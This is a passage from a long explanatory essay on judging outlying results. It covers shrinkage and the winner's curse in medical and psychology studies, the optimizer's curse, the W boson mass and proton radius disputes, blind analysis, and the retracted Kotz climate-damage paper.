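| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 1.16 | 1.44 | 86% |

The results in the first row just missed significance, but they are exaggerated at least as much as those that just reached it, so selection at the 0.05 threshold is only part of the problem. If a noisy estimate looks fairly large, its size is probably partly due to luck, whether or not a journal used a threshold.

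Shrinkage can make a trial look more encouraging than its official conclusion. In the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial, doctors treated patients with septic shock according to how quickly blood returned to their fingertips. The death rate was 0.75 times that of the comparison group, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.55 to 1.02, so the investigators concluded that the method "did not reduce" deaths. After shrinkage, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn estimate a death rate of about 0.84 times the comparison group's, with a 91 percent probability that the method helps.

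### How much to shrink depends on the field

van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, compare two kinds of research. One set contains 178 phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come last before a drug's approval, all of which compared a treatment with a placebo. The other contains 86 psychology experiments from the project that repeated 100 published studies. They used only the repeats, which should be free of the selection that affected the originals.

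For a result that is just significant, the right correction is to divide the estimate by 1.15 in the phase 3 trials and by 1.7 in psychology. An estimated effect of 10 would shrink to 8.7 in the trials and 5.9 in psychology. The chance that the true effect goes in the opposite direction is about 3 percent in the trials and 9 percent in psychology.

Phase 3 trials need less correction because companies invest heavily in them and usually have good reason to expect an effect, so the trials tend to have high power. But a phase 3 trial is also a medical trial, and a reader who used the distribution for all Cochrane trials would divide the same estimate by about 1.6. Neither divisor is wrong for its own group, but a reader who knows that a trial is phase 3 should use the narrower group. Narrowing it further, though, leaves fewer studies from which to estimate the prior.

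### What follow-up studies find

These corrections rely on a statistical model, so it helps to check what happens when researchers retest a striking result. *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis, 2012) looked for significant results with an odds ratio of at least 5, meaning the odds of an outcome were at least five times as high in one group as in the other. The search covered 228,220 trials on more than 85,000 topics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Striking study results, little reliability* (2012).

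KQED reported that just under 10 percent of the studies found such an effect, and that more than 90 percent of those effects became smaller after further research. Ioannidis told KQED that the effects did not necessarily disappear. Most of the large effects came from small studies, as expected from the winner's curse.

Medical Xpress' *Most large treatment effects of medical interventions come from small studies* (2012) reports that only one treatment in the database had a large benefit for survival without major concerns about the evidence. It was a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure. A reader who adjusted every very large effect downward would have been right in most cases but would have greatly underestimated this machine's benefit.

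Similarly, the repeats in the psychology project found effects that were, on average, half as large as the originals. Chen and colleagues note that only 17 percent of the repeats found larger effects than the originals, when about half should have if the original estimates had not been selected for size. Van Zwet and Gelman's model suggests dividing such estimates by about 1.5 to 2, which roughly agrees with the project's result even though the model used none of the original estimates.

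Chen and colleagues also analysed 326,060 results from the abstracts of medical papers published between 2000 and 2018. They estimate that a significant result was 7 to 25 times as likely to appear in an abstract as a non-significant one. Even a perfect repeat of a study with a just-significant result would reach significance in the same direction only about a quarter of the time.

They apply their method to a trial that tried to prevent infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, by removing it from patients' skin and noses. The trial reported a 30 percent lower infection rate. Their correction shrinks that reduction to about 20 percent and gives an exact repeat a 31 to 33 percent chance of reaching significance.

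A histogram of z-values from published medical papers has a deep gap between −2 and 2, where the non-significant results should be. *The fifth anniversary of a viral histogram* (Erik van Zwet, 2025) explains that the sharp drop must come from selection, and that researchers' skill at choosing sample sizes, which some readers had suggested, can't account for it. Even if every team knew the true effect and planned for exactly 80 percent power, noise would still put one result in five below the threshold, and the histogram would decline smoothly there. Some of the drop is due to authors who publish a non-significant result but leave out its confidence interval.

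### Choosing the best-looking option

The winner's curse can occur even when every result is available and no one applies a significance test. Suppose an official compares ten sprays that all reduce losses by 2 points, using an unbiased trial of each with a standard error of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 3.5 on average. The official will choose that spray and be disappointed when it reduces losses by only 2 points.

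James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper of the same name. It applies whenever someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. The problem is worse when some estimates are much noisier than others, because a noisy estimate is more likely to be very high.

Suppose spray A reduces losses by 3 points and its trial has a standard error of 0.5. Spray B reduces losses by only 2 points, but its trial has a standard error of 3. Spray B will look better 37 percent of the time. When it does, its estimated benefit averages 5 points, two and a half times the true figure.

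Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates toward the prior mean before comparing them. Suppose the trials report 3 points for A and 5 for B, and the official's prior for any spray is 2 points with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for A shrinks to 2.8 and B's to 2.3, so A is ahead. If all the estimates had the same standard error and the same prior, shrinkage would lower the official's expectations but not change the ranking.

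### Karnofsky's argument about charities

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied similar reasoning to charity in a 2011 blog post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. An option's expected value is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Some donors calculate this for each charity by multiplying a series of rough guesses, then give to the charity with the highest figure. Karnofsky argued that these figures are noisy estimates, which donors should combine with a prior about how much good charities usually do.

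The consequences are dramatic when the error grows with the estimate, as it often does in rough calculations. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate *X* has a standard error that is also *X*. The adjusted value is

$$\frac{X}{1+X^2}$$

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.001. The larger the claim in these examples, the lower the donor's final estimate should be. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a higher report must raise the final estimate, because that theorem requires a fixed standard error.

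The main reply is that the prior may not be a bell curve. A bell curve treats a charity 1,000 times better than usual as practically impossible, but the best charities may really be many times better than typical ones. With a Cauchy prior, the adjusted value in the same example levels off at just under 1 as *X* grows, instead of sinking toward zero.

That is still a huge reduction from an estimate of 1,000. The heavy tails matter much more when the estimate is fairly precise. If its standard error were 200, the bell-curve prior would reduce it to 0.025, while the Cauchy prior would leave it at about 900.

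Karnofsky is right that nobody should take a rough estimate literally, and both priors support that. A very high estimate may still deserve some weight. How much depends on how widely charities really differ and how large the errors in the calculation are, and donors have little direct evidence about either. Karnofsky doubted that donors could usually make the adjustment with an explicit formula.

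GiveWell puts numbers on some of its adjustments. For example, it cuts the deworming trial's estimated income gain by 87 percent, from 10 percent a year to about 1.3 percent. If we interpret that cut as the result of combining the trial with a prior centered on zero, using bell curves for both, the trial's standard error is 2.6 times the prior's standard deviation. For a result that was just significant, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, the prior's standard deviation would be about 2 percentage points.

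### Can shrinkage hide real discoveries?

Any rule that discounts large effects will discount some that are real. Van Zwet and Gelman acknowledge that too much shrinkage could cause people to miss discoveries. A reader of Gelman's blog made a related objection in 2017, that someone with a new teaching method may feel that the failures of older, worse methods should not count against it.

The objection has some force, because a prior is less reliable when the earlier studies are less comparable. But nearly all researchers think their own method is better than earlier ones, and most of the earlier researchers thought the same about theirs. Anyone who wants to exempt a study from the prior should be able to point to a specific difference, such as a new mechanism or a much larger dose. *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023) calls it "kind of irresponsible" to ignore the thousands of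 medical trials that came before.

The prior itself may also be inflated, which is a harder problem. In the same discussion, Stuart Buck and Jon Baron pointed out that a researcher could build a prior from earlier studies selected for large effects. Gelman agreed that biased published estimates don't justify a prior, and wanted researchers to expose their priors to criticism by stating them openly.

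Gelman's example is a programme for young children in Jamaica that appeared to raise their adult earnings by 42 percent, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 82 percent. Gelman suggests a plausible prior might be centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which would reduce the estimate to about 8 percent. An enthusiast might instead centre the prior on 20 percent, with the same standard deviation, and get about 24 percent. That is still well below 42 percent, but about three times the estimate from the first prior.

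Even the Cochrane data are probably affected by some selective publication. If so, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn say, the true power is likely to be lower and the exaggeration greater than they estimate. Van Zwet and Gelman recommend building priors from replication studies, from studies that journals accepted before the results were known, and from reviews that searched for unpublished work. Chen and colleagues instead used only clearly significant results and inferred how many others were missing. Their method does not rely on the gap in the histogram, but its answers are less precise. With the fewest assumptions, they could say only that between 5 and 21 percent of studies have at least 80 percent power.

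The crop reader's prior could have the same problem. If journals prefer studies that find serious damage, the eight earlier estimates may also be too high, and the reader should shrink the new estimate toward a number below 3.

### When the correction should be small

A study's estimate needs little shrinkage if its standard error is small compared with how much true effects vary in its field. If the true benefits of sprays have a standard deviation of 1 point around zero, an estimate with a standard error of 1 point should shrink by half. An estimate with a standard error of 0.33 should shrink by about 10 percent, and one with a standard error of 0.1 by only about 1 percent.

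It also helps if the team registered its plan in advance and would have published whatever it found. Erik van Zwet suggests that the Cochrane trials show no appreciable gap because clinical trials usually have an approved protocol and cost too much to abandon, and because withholding the results would be unfair to the participants. But even when a small trial is preregistered and honestly reported, its result is noisy and needs as much shrinkage as the result of any other trial of the same size.

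The ninth crop study is precise enough that selection for significance can hardly explain its result. Its estimate of 9 percent is nine standard errors from zero. If the true loss were 3 percent, a survey with a standard error of 1 percentage point would reach significance 85 percent of the time, and the significant estimates would average only about 3.3 percent.

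## How did physicists find out which measurement was wrong?

Physicists sometimes settle a dispute over an outlying result by finding the fault, as they did with OPERA's loose cable. In two other recent disputes, over the mass of the W boson (a particle that carries the weak nuclear force) and the size of the proton, nobody has found the fault, so physicists had to rely on new measurements. Each dispute began with a single result that was very precise and far from what physicists expected. Later experiments have gone against the W boson result and confirmed the proton result.

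### Weighing the W boson

The Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, links the W boson's mass to other quantities that physicists have measured. It predicts about 80,357 MeV, give or take 6. (An MeV is a million electronvolts, and a proton has a mass of 938.)

A W boson decays almost as soon as it forms, so physicists have to work out its mass from the particles it leaves behind. In the decays they use at modern colliders, it turns into a neutrino, which escapes undetected, and either an electron or a muon, the electron's heavier relative. If the W boson is at rest, the two particles share its energy equally, so the visible particle's momentum perpendicular to the beam tends to be close to half the W boson's mass. Physicists measure that momentum from how much a magnetic field bends the particle's path. They then simulate the spread of momenta for many possible W boson masses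 and see which mass best fits the data.

The CDF team measured the W boson's mass using collisions of protons and antiprotons at Fermilab, near Chicago. Duke University's *Weighing in on a Puzzling Particle Heavyweight* (2025) describes the main instrument as a can-shaped chamber with 30,240 wires, which recorded each particle's position at 96 points. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CDF II detector* (Aaltonen, Amerio and colleagues, 2022) reports a mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, based on 4.2 million W bosons. This is seven standard errors above the prediction, and the team reported it as more precise than all previous measurements combined.

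In 2022, CDF's result conflicted less with other experiments than with the theory, so the theory was the strongest reason to doubt it. ATLAS, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, had found 80,370 ± 19, about 3 combined standard errors from CDF's value.

CMS, a second team at the Large Hadron Collider, then measured the W boson's mass with almost the same precision. The CMS Collaboration's *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) uses 117 million decays into muons and a tracker made of silicon instead of wires. To test the method, the team applied it to the Z boson, whose mass physicists already know to within about 2 MeV. A Z boson can decay into two visible muons, so the team ignored one of them, as if it were a neutrino, and estimated the mass from the other. The result was 6 MeV too low, within the uncertainty of 14 MeV.

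For the W boson, CMS found 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV. The gap between the two teams, in combined standard errors, is

$$z=\frac{80{,}433.5-80{,}360.2}{\sqrt{9.4^2+9.9^2}}=\frac{73.3}{13.7}\approx 5.4$$

If the errors followed a bell curve of the stated width, two sound measurements would disagree this much about once in 13 million pairs. In Bailey's data, 2.4 percent of pairs in particle physics disagreed by more than 5 standard deviations, so an overlooked error is a far better explanation than bad luck. "We can't both be right," says Ashutosh Kotwal, a Duke physicist who worked on the CDF measurement.

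### The official average leaves CDF out

Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar (2026), in *Mass and Width of the W Boson*, list these published results:

| Measurement | Particles collided | W boson mass (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| LEP (four experiments combined) | Electrons and positrons | 80,376 ± 33 |
| D0 | Protons and antiprotons | 80,383 ± 23 |
| LHCb | Protons | 80,354 ± 32 |
| ATLAS (updated) | Protons | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
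| CMS | Protons | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |
| CDF | Protons and antiprotons | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |

If we treat the six measurements as independent, their inverse-variance weighted average is 80,391 ± 6 MeV. This is 42 MeV below CDF's result and 31 MeV above CMS's, more than three standard errors from each, yet its own error is smaller than either of theirs.

The six measurements are not fully independent. Every team that collides protons needs a model of how the quarks and gluons inside them share the momentum, and an error in that model can affect several results at once. A working group with members from the experiments therefore adjusted the measurements to a common model and estimated how their errors were correlated. This work also widened CDF's uncertainty. *Status of the W boson mass* (Bozzi and Schott, 2025) gives the wider figure as about 16 MeV.

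The group then calculated the probability that the results would scatter at least this widely if all the uncertainties were right. In its May 2026 update, this probability was 0.06 percent with CDF included and 96.9 percent without it. The official world average, 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV, excludes CDF.

Removing the most distant value from any set improves the agreement, so the jump to 96.9 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The group had run a better test before CMS had a result. In *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements*, Amoroso, Andari and colleagues (2024) removed each measurement in turn. With the proton model they preferred, removing CDF raised the compatibility to 91 percent, while removing any other measurement left it below 2 percent.

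We can also check the two precise results, CDF and CMS, against the other four experiments. The simple average of those four is about 80,370 ± 11, which is 0.7 combined standard errors from CMS and 4.3 from CDF.

Another option would be to keep all six results and widen the error bars until they agree. Grünewald and colleagues do this for the W boson's width, multiplying the error of the average by 1.7 because three measurements disagree mildly. For the mass, Amoroso and colleagues objected that widening the error bars assumes the experiments share an underestimated uncertainty, which they thought unlikely. The average would also still fall between the two groups of results.

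Leaving CDF out seems the better choice, but the official ±7.7 doesn't account for the chance that excluding it was a mistake. A careful reader would still assign a small probability to values near 80,433.

### Has anyone found CDF's mistake?

No one has found an error in CDF's analysis that would explain the gap. In February 2025, Kotwal published the first part of an internal audit, which checked whether the chamber's wires might have been slightly out of place. Every possible shift was too small to matter. CERN Courier's *CDF addresses W-mass doubt* (2025) reports that the audit used muons from cosmic rays and confirmed the stated momentum accuracy of 25 parts per million.

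A simple error in the momentum scale was already unlikely. To account for the whole gap, CDF's momenta would have to be too high by about 900 parts per million, 36 times the stated uncertainty. The same error would have raised CDF's value for the Z boson's mass by about 83 MeV, but the value CDF measured from pairs of muons was 91,192.0 ± 7.5 MeV, only 4 MeV above the accepted figure. If CDF is wrong, the fault probably affects W bosons much more than Z bosons. It could be in how CDF treated the unseen neutrino or the W boson's own motion, for example.

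There are some hints of a problem with CDF's result. The team's earlier result, based on about a quarter of the same data, came to 80,400.5 after they updated it with their newer methods. Aaltonen and colleagues put its consistency with the final result at only about the one-percent level. Bozzi and Schott trace most of the difference to the muon data. They think only new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data might resolve the matter.

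Bozzi and Schott are also not sure that CMS was fully justified in letting the data narrow some of the theoretical uncertainties in its analysis. If it wasn't, CMS's error bar may be too small, though its central value still agrees with the other experiments.

Fermilab, the laboratory where CDF ran, called the W mass mystery settled in the headline of *New results from the CMS experiment*. CDF's members still stand by their measurement. Most of the evidence is against them, but it comes from other groups' results rather than from a known mistake in CDF's work.

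### A smaller proton

A proton has no sharp edge, so physicists describe its size by how far its electric charge extends. For many years they accepted a value of about 0.876 femtometres, according to *Physicists confirm proton radius is smaller than we thought* (Dumé, 2026). A femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre. Some teams had measured the radius by bouncing electrons off hydrogen, and others by studying hydrogen's energy levels with light.

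The second method works because an electron can pass through the proton. In a state called 2S, the electron spends a small part of its time inside the proton, where the proton's charge pulls it in opposing directions and the pulls partly cancel. A larger proton therefore holds the electron less tightly. In a neighbouring state, 2P, the electron is almost never inside the proton. Physicists can work out the proton's radius by measuring the energy needed to lift an electron from 2S to 2P.

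In 2010 a team led by Randolf Pohl did this with muons in place of electrons. A muon is 207 times as heavy as an electron, so it orbits nearly 200 times closer to the proton. Because the orbit is smaller in all three dimensions, its volume is millions of times smaller, and the muon is millions of times more likely to be inside the proton at any moment. According to Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Finally Nail the Proton's Size, and Hope Dies*, this makes the measurement several million times more sensitive to the proton's size.

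Pohl's team found a proton radius of 0.8418 ± 0.0007 femtometres, 4 percent below the average of more than two dozen earlier measurements. Either the old measurements were wrong, or the new one was, or both were right and muons interact with protons in some unknown way. Physicists wrote hundreds of papers about the last possibility.

Physicists could separate these explanations by measuring ordinary hydrogen again, more accurately. If the proton really appeared smaller only when measured with muons, better measurements with electrons should have stayed near 0.876. In 2019 Eric Hessels and colleagues in Toronto reported 0.833 ± 0.01 from ordinary hydrogen. That agreed with Pohl's value and was more than four of its own standard errors below the old one. Some other groups' results were near the old value, and some were near the new one.

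Two measurements of ordinary hydrogen published in 2026 seem to have ended the argument. A team at the Max Planck Institute of Quantum Optics in Germany, where Pohl was working in 2010, used a laser to lift electrons from 2S to a much higher state, 6P. The institute's *Precision to the thirteenth decimal place* (2026) explains that the main difficulty was the atoms' motion. Even at −268 °C, hydrogen atoms move as fast as an airliner, which changes the frequency of the light they meet, just as a siren changes pitch when an ambulance passes. This would cause an error in the sixth decimal place, and the team needed accuracy to twelve.

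The team sent two laser beams through the atoms in opposite directions so that the two shifts cancelled. But opposing beams form a standing wave, which also shifts the frequency slightly, so the team had to calculate that effect. They finished taking data in 2019 and then spent years checking everything that could have disturbed the measurement.

They measured a proton radius of 0.8406 femtometres, which agrees with the muon result and rules out the old discrepancy by more than five standard deviations. At Colorado State University, Dylan Yost's team measured three other transitions, in which the atom absorbs two particles of light instead of one, and its result also agreed very well.

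Physicists now trust the smaller radius. According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Experiments with hydrogen confirm fundamental quantum theory*, it is still unclear why the old values were too large.

### Why only one of the outliers held up

Pohl's measurement was precise because the proton's size affected its signal millions of times as strongly as in ordinary hydrogen, so a small fault in the laser or the calibration mattered much less. CDF lacked this advantage because it looked for the same patterns in the same kind of debris as rival experiments. Its precision depended on keeping many small errors under control. Aaltonen and colleagues list eleven sources of systematic error, none larger than 4 MeV, so a single missed error of 70 MeV would be larger than all of them combined.

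CMS relies on the same kind of bookkeeping. Physicists trust it over CDF because independent measurements support its result, not because of this difference. LEP collided electrons with positrons at precisely known energies and could reconstruct the W boson more completely. D0 used the same collider as CDF and similar simulations, but got a lower mass. Bozzi and Schott consider a shared modelling error an unlikely explanation, because the working group applied the same model to all the measurements from proton collisions and CDF's result still disagreed with the others.

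The earlier proton measurements all used electrons, which are barely affected by the proton's size, so small experimental errors could become large errors in the radius. Physicists knew about this shared weakness in 2010. It doesn't explain why the measurements tended to err upward, but it was a reason to trust them less than their quantity alone would justify.

Physicists also had to reject more to accept CDF's mass than to accept Pohl's radius. If CDF's mass was right, several other experiments were wrong and the Standard Model was incomplete. Pohl's radius contradicted only the older measurements, because the Standard Model does not predict the proton's radius. New physics was necessary only if both Pohl's radius and the older value were right.

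The ninth crop study would resemble Pohl's if it had grown diseased and healthy plots side by side and weighed the harvests, while the other eight studies had asked farmers for their impressions. It would resemble CDF's if it had used much the same questionnaire as the other eight but claimed smaller errors.

Two famous cases, however, don't show how often outlying results turn out to be right. People remember the proton radius because the outlier was right and OPERA because its claim was spectacular, but hardly anyone remembers an outlier that its own authors corrected a month later. A reader can cite the proton to defend a surprising study or the neutrinos to dismiss it. To find a base rate, we would need to list every outlying result in a field as it appeared, before anyone knew the outcome, and follow them all. Bailey's figures show how often measurements disagree, but not how often the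 newer one is right.

### What happens when people check only the surprises

In both disputes, the outlier led physicists to re-examine the conflicting measurements too. Hessels had wanted to measure hydrogen since the 1980s, and the proton puzzle finally got him to do it. CERN Courier's *W mass snaps back* reports that CDF's result prompted the ATLAS team to revisit its own 2017 analysis. The updated value stayed close to the prediction, with a smaller uncertainty.

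Physicists often look for errors only in the surprising result. Richard Feynman gave the best-known example in a 1974 speech to graduates of the California Institute of Technology. Robert Millikan's value for the electron's charge was slightly too low, and Feynman said that later physicists each got a value a little higher than the last until they reached the right one. He said they looked harder for errors when their number was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his. Feynman gave no figures, so his story is better as an illustration than as evidence, but Birge described the same habit in measurements of the speed of light.

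This habit can mislead everyone even if every correction is valid. Suppose the true crop loss is 5 percent, but the accepted figure is 3. A third of new surveys contain a mistake that adds 2 points, a third contain one that subtracts 2 points, and the rest contain none. Teams that get an estimate well above 3 search for mistakes and fix any that exist. Teams that get 3 publish without searching.

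| Mistake in the survey | Estimate with no checking | Estimate if only high results get checked | Estimate if every result gets checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 points | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Subtracts 2 points | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Average** | **5** | **4.3** | **5** |

Selective checking makes individual surveys more accurate, since fewer of them contain a mistake. But their average is less accurate than if nobody had checked anything, because the remaining mistakes all shift the results in the same direction. The published results also agree more closely than unchecked ones would, so readers would be more confident in the wrong figure.

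In Dumé's *New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions* (2026), Kenneth Long, the CMS study's lead author, calls the result "just a huge relief to be honest". Anyone relieved to get the answer they expected would be tempted to stop looking for errors.

### Hiding the answer until the work is done

Physicists guard against this temptation with *blind analysis*, which keeps researchers from seeing their result until they have settled how to calculate it. In a common version, a computer adds a secret random number to the answer. The team can still calibrate its instruments, compare subsets of the data and look for mistakes, because the same number shifts every version of the answer equally. But nobody can tell whether a correction brings the answer closer to the expected value. Once the team agrees that the analysis is finished, it removes the secret number and reports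 the result.

The CMS team used a secret number between −500 and 500 MeV. It also chose its main model of the proton before seeing the result, so it could not pick whichever model gave the mass it liked best. It later repeated the analysis with seven alternative models.

CDF also blinded its analysis, using a secret number between −50 and 50 MeV. *A precise measurement of the W-boson mass* (2013) describes how the team had similarly hidden its value for the Z boson's mass during an earlier calibration.

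The smaller range gave CDF less protection, because its final result was 76 MeV above the prediction. If every secret number in the range was equally likely, there was about a three-in-four chance that the disguised mass was more than 50 MeV above the prediction. In that case, anyone who compared the two would have known that the real mass was above the prediction too. But knowing this would hardly explain CDF's high result, since it would have encouraged the team to look for reasons to lower it.

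Blind analysis can't reveal an error that nobody has thought of, so a blind result can still be badly wrong. It may also increase the number of outlying results that readers see, because teams can't adjust them toward the accepted value. Readers are still better off, because when several blind analyses agree, the agreement is much less likely to come from teams having stopped checking once they reached the accepted value.

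The ninth crop team could have done the same. A colleague outside the team could have added a secret amount to every loss figure and removed it only after the team had decided which fields to exclude and how to convert visible damage into lost grain. That would have stopped the team from choosing methods because they gave a result near 3 percent, or one striking enough for a headline. It would not have helped if farmers had shown the team only their worst fields, because that error would already have been in the data.

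## What happened when central banks adopted an unusually high estimate?

In 2024, a network of central banks adopted an unusually high estimate of the economic damage from climate change within seven months of its publication. The authors retracted the paper the following year.

The estimate came from *The economic commitment of climate change* (2024), a paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. It projected that by 2049 average world income would be 19 percent lower than without climate change. People would generally still be richer than today, because the comparison is with a future economy that has grown without climate damage.

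The projected loss for 2100 under very high emissions was 62 percent. The critics Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang described this as about three times larger than similar earlier estimates (Retraction Watch, 2025).

### From a hot year to a smaller economy

Hot countries differ from cold ones in much besides temperature, so comparing their incomes says little about what warming does. Kotz and colleagues instead compared each region with itself over time. They used weather and income records from more than 1,600 regions over 40 years and asked whether a region's economy grew more slowly during and after years in which its weather changed. With temperature as the only weather variable, a simplified version of their model is

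$$g_{r,t}=a_r+\sum_{k=0}^{10} b_k\,\Delta T_{r,t-k}+e_{r,t}$$

Here *g* is the growth of region *r* in year *t*, *a* is that region's usual growth, and Δ*T* is the change in temperature from the year before. Each *b* is the effect of a temperature change on growth *k* years later. The *residual*, *e*, is the part of growth the model can't explain. The full model also included day-to-day temperature swings and three measures of rainfall, and it let the effects depend on the local climate.

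The long-run loss depends heavily on the delayed effects. Suppose one degree of permanent warming cuts a region's growth by half a percentage point in the first year. If growth then returns to normal, income stays 0.5 percent below its old path, which economists call a *level effect*. If the cut recurs in each of the next ten years, income ends up 5.4 percent below that path. If the cut recurs every year forever, which economists call a *growth effect*, income is 22 percent lower after 50 years and still falling further behind.

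Kotz and colleagues took a middle course on how long the damage persists. They found that temperature effects lasted 8 to 10 years and rainfall effects about 4, and assumed nothing beyond that. They called this a lower bound. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, a critic named Hopper thought this bound too high and wanted a model with fewer delayed effects.

To project future losses, the team fed the results of 21 climate models into the estimated relationship and got a "likely range" of 11 to 29 percent for the mid-century loss. In climate science, that term means a probability of about two in three, so a 95% range would be wider. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, it would run from near zero to almost 40 percent.

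### Into the central banks' scenarios

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks and their supervisors use in stress tests. These tests estimate how a bank would cope with specified bad conditions. Each scenario needs a *damage function*, a formula that estimates the economic output lost to changes in the climate.

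In November 2024 the network replaced its old damage function with the one from Kotz and colleagues. The NGFS (2024) overview reports that estimated losses from gradual climate change rose by a factor of 2 to 4. The estimated total loss of world output in 2050 rose from 5 to 15 percent under current policies, and from 2 to 7 percent if governments cut net emissions to zero by 2050.

The losses would have risen even more if the network had not also changed which percentile of the damage function it used. Aerts, Stracca and Trzcinska explain in *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* that earlier scenarios used the 95th percentile of the old function, which came from a moderate study, because its central estimate looked too low. The new scenarios used the median of the new function, which came from a study with very high estimates.

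Aerts and colleagues at the European Central Bank gave three arguments for the new function. It used data from more years and more regions. It covered more kinds of weather and more lasting effects. Its high losses were "severe but plausible", which suits a stress test, because a supervisor who relies on a low estimate may leave banks unprepared. They noted that the losses were in the upper range of the literature, but not the highest.

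They also warned that the uncertainty was large. The NGFS overview included the same warning and listed things the scenarios left out, such as migration and long-term adaptation. Neither caveat would have alerted a reader to a mistake in the data.

### Leaving out one country at a time

Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang found the mistake with *leave-one-out analysis*, which repeats a calculation, leaving out a different piece of the data each time. If the answer barely changes, it doesn't depend much on any single piece.

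The plain average of the nine crop studies' estimates is 3.7 percent. Removing any one of the first eight gives an average between 3.6 and 3.9 percent, but removing the ninth gives 3.0 percent. The physicists who combined the W boson measurements also removed each experiment in turn.

Bearpark and colleagues removed one country at a time from the climate study. The Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* reports that removing any country except Uzbekistan changed the projections only slightly. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19 to 6 percent by 2050 and from 62 to 23 percent by 2100.

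In the Uzbek data, output appeared to fall by almost 90 percent in 2000 and to rise by more than 90 percent in some regions in 2010. World Bank figures show much steadier growth.

One small country could matter so much among 1,600 regions because a standard regression minimizes the sum of the *squared* residuals. A miss of 90 percentage points adds as much to that sum as 900 misses of 3 points, so the fitted relationship shifts a lot to reduce that one large miss.

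The weather matters too. In a regression with one weather variable *x* and many observations, removing observation *i* changes the estimated effect *b* by roughly

$$b-b_{(i)}\approx\frac{(x_i-\bar{x})\,e_i}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2}$$

where *b*₍ᵢ₎ is the estimate without that observation. A wild growth figure does little harm if the weather was ordinary, because the first factor is then close to zero. But the model matched each year's growth with weather changes from as many as eleven years, which gave the Uzbek swings many chances to coincide with something unusual.

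A leave-one-out analysis can show that a result depends on one country, but not that the country's data are wrong. That country might have had the only really informative drought in the dataset, and dropping it would then discard the best evidence. The method can also miss errors that affect several countries, since removing any one leaves the others in place. The second step, examining the Uzbek figures themselves, was therefore necessary.

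PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the fault to Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999, which had been converted using market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onward came from the country's statistical agency, so output seemed to collapse in 2000, when the source changed. This does not explain the reported jump in 2010.

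### Twenty regions that count as one and a half

The second criticism would apply even if every figure in the dataset were correct. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, argues that the study's uncertainty ranges were much too narrow because they were calculated as if regions of the same country were independent. Schötz works at the Technical University of Munich and PIK.

The study divided each country into an average of about 20 regions. A national recession or banking crisis hits most of them together. Schötz measured this by checking whether the residuals of different regions rose and fell in the same years. Within a country, the average correlation was 0.65.

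The formula we used for the eight crop studies shows how serious this is. Twenty regions with a correlation of 0.65 are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{20}{1+19\times0.65}\approx 1.5$$

independent regions. If the regions of a country also shared the same weather changes, the correct standard error would be about 3.7 times the one calculated for independent regions. Real weather varies within a country, so the true factor is probably smaller. Still, the extra regions that Aerts and colleagues counted as a strength added far less information than their number suggested.

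Kotz and colleagues had allowed for correlation only between different years in the same region. Schötz found almost no such correlation, with an average of −0.03 for all pairs of years and 0.03 for consecutive years.

The same choice affected their *bootstrap*, a way to estimate uncertainty by drawing many artificial datasets from the real one and repeating the analysis on each. They drew whole regional histories independently, so a national shock that hit 20 regions counted as 20 separate pieces of evidence. When Schötz drew the data in blocks that kept a country's regions together, the uncertainty ranges became much wider. Average annual temperature, which accounted for most of the projected damage, no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth.

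Schötz writes that climate change poses substantial risks to the economy, but that this study does not provide the robust evidence needed to inform policy. The ranges are so wide that the data are compatible with both large and small losses.

The correction also undermines the word "commitment" in the study's title. Kotz and colleagues said the world was committed to the damage before 2049 because, until then, their projections for high and low emissions were statistically indistinguishable. With Schötz's wider ranges, the projections remain indistinguishable until at least 2100, so by the same reasoning the world would be committed to this whole century's damage, whatever it emitted. But noisier data only make the benefit of emission cuts harder to detect, without making the cuts less effective.

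### Seventeen percent instead of nineteen

The authors published a revised analysis in August 2025, at the same time as the first critique. They corrected the Uzbek figures and dropped growth rates that spanned a change of data source. They also added a term to the model to absorb slow, curved trends in each economy, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart.

The revision lowered the estimated mid-century loss from 19 to 17 percent and widened the likely range from 11–29 to 6–31 percent. Estimated annual damage by then fell from 38 trillion to 32 trillion dollars, or from about six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C to about five times. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) says the core findings hold.

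Removing Uzbekistan had given 6 percent, and correcting its data gave 17 percent. Both results can be right, because the correction also changed the model. According to the Daily Herald, Hsiang objected that scientists should not alter an experiment to get the result they hope for. PIK replies that each change responded to a problem the critics had raised.

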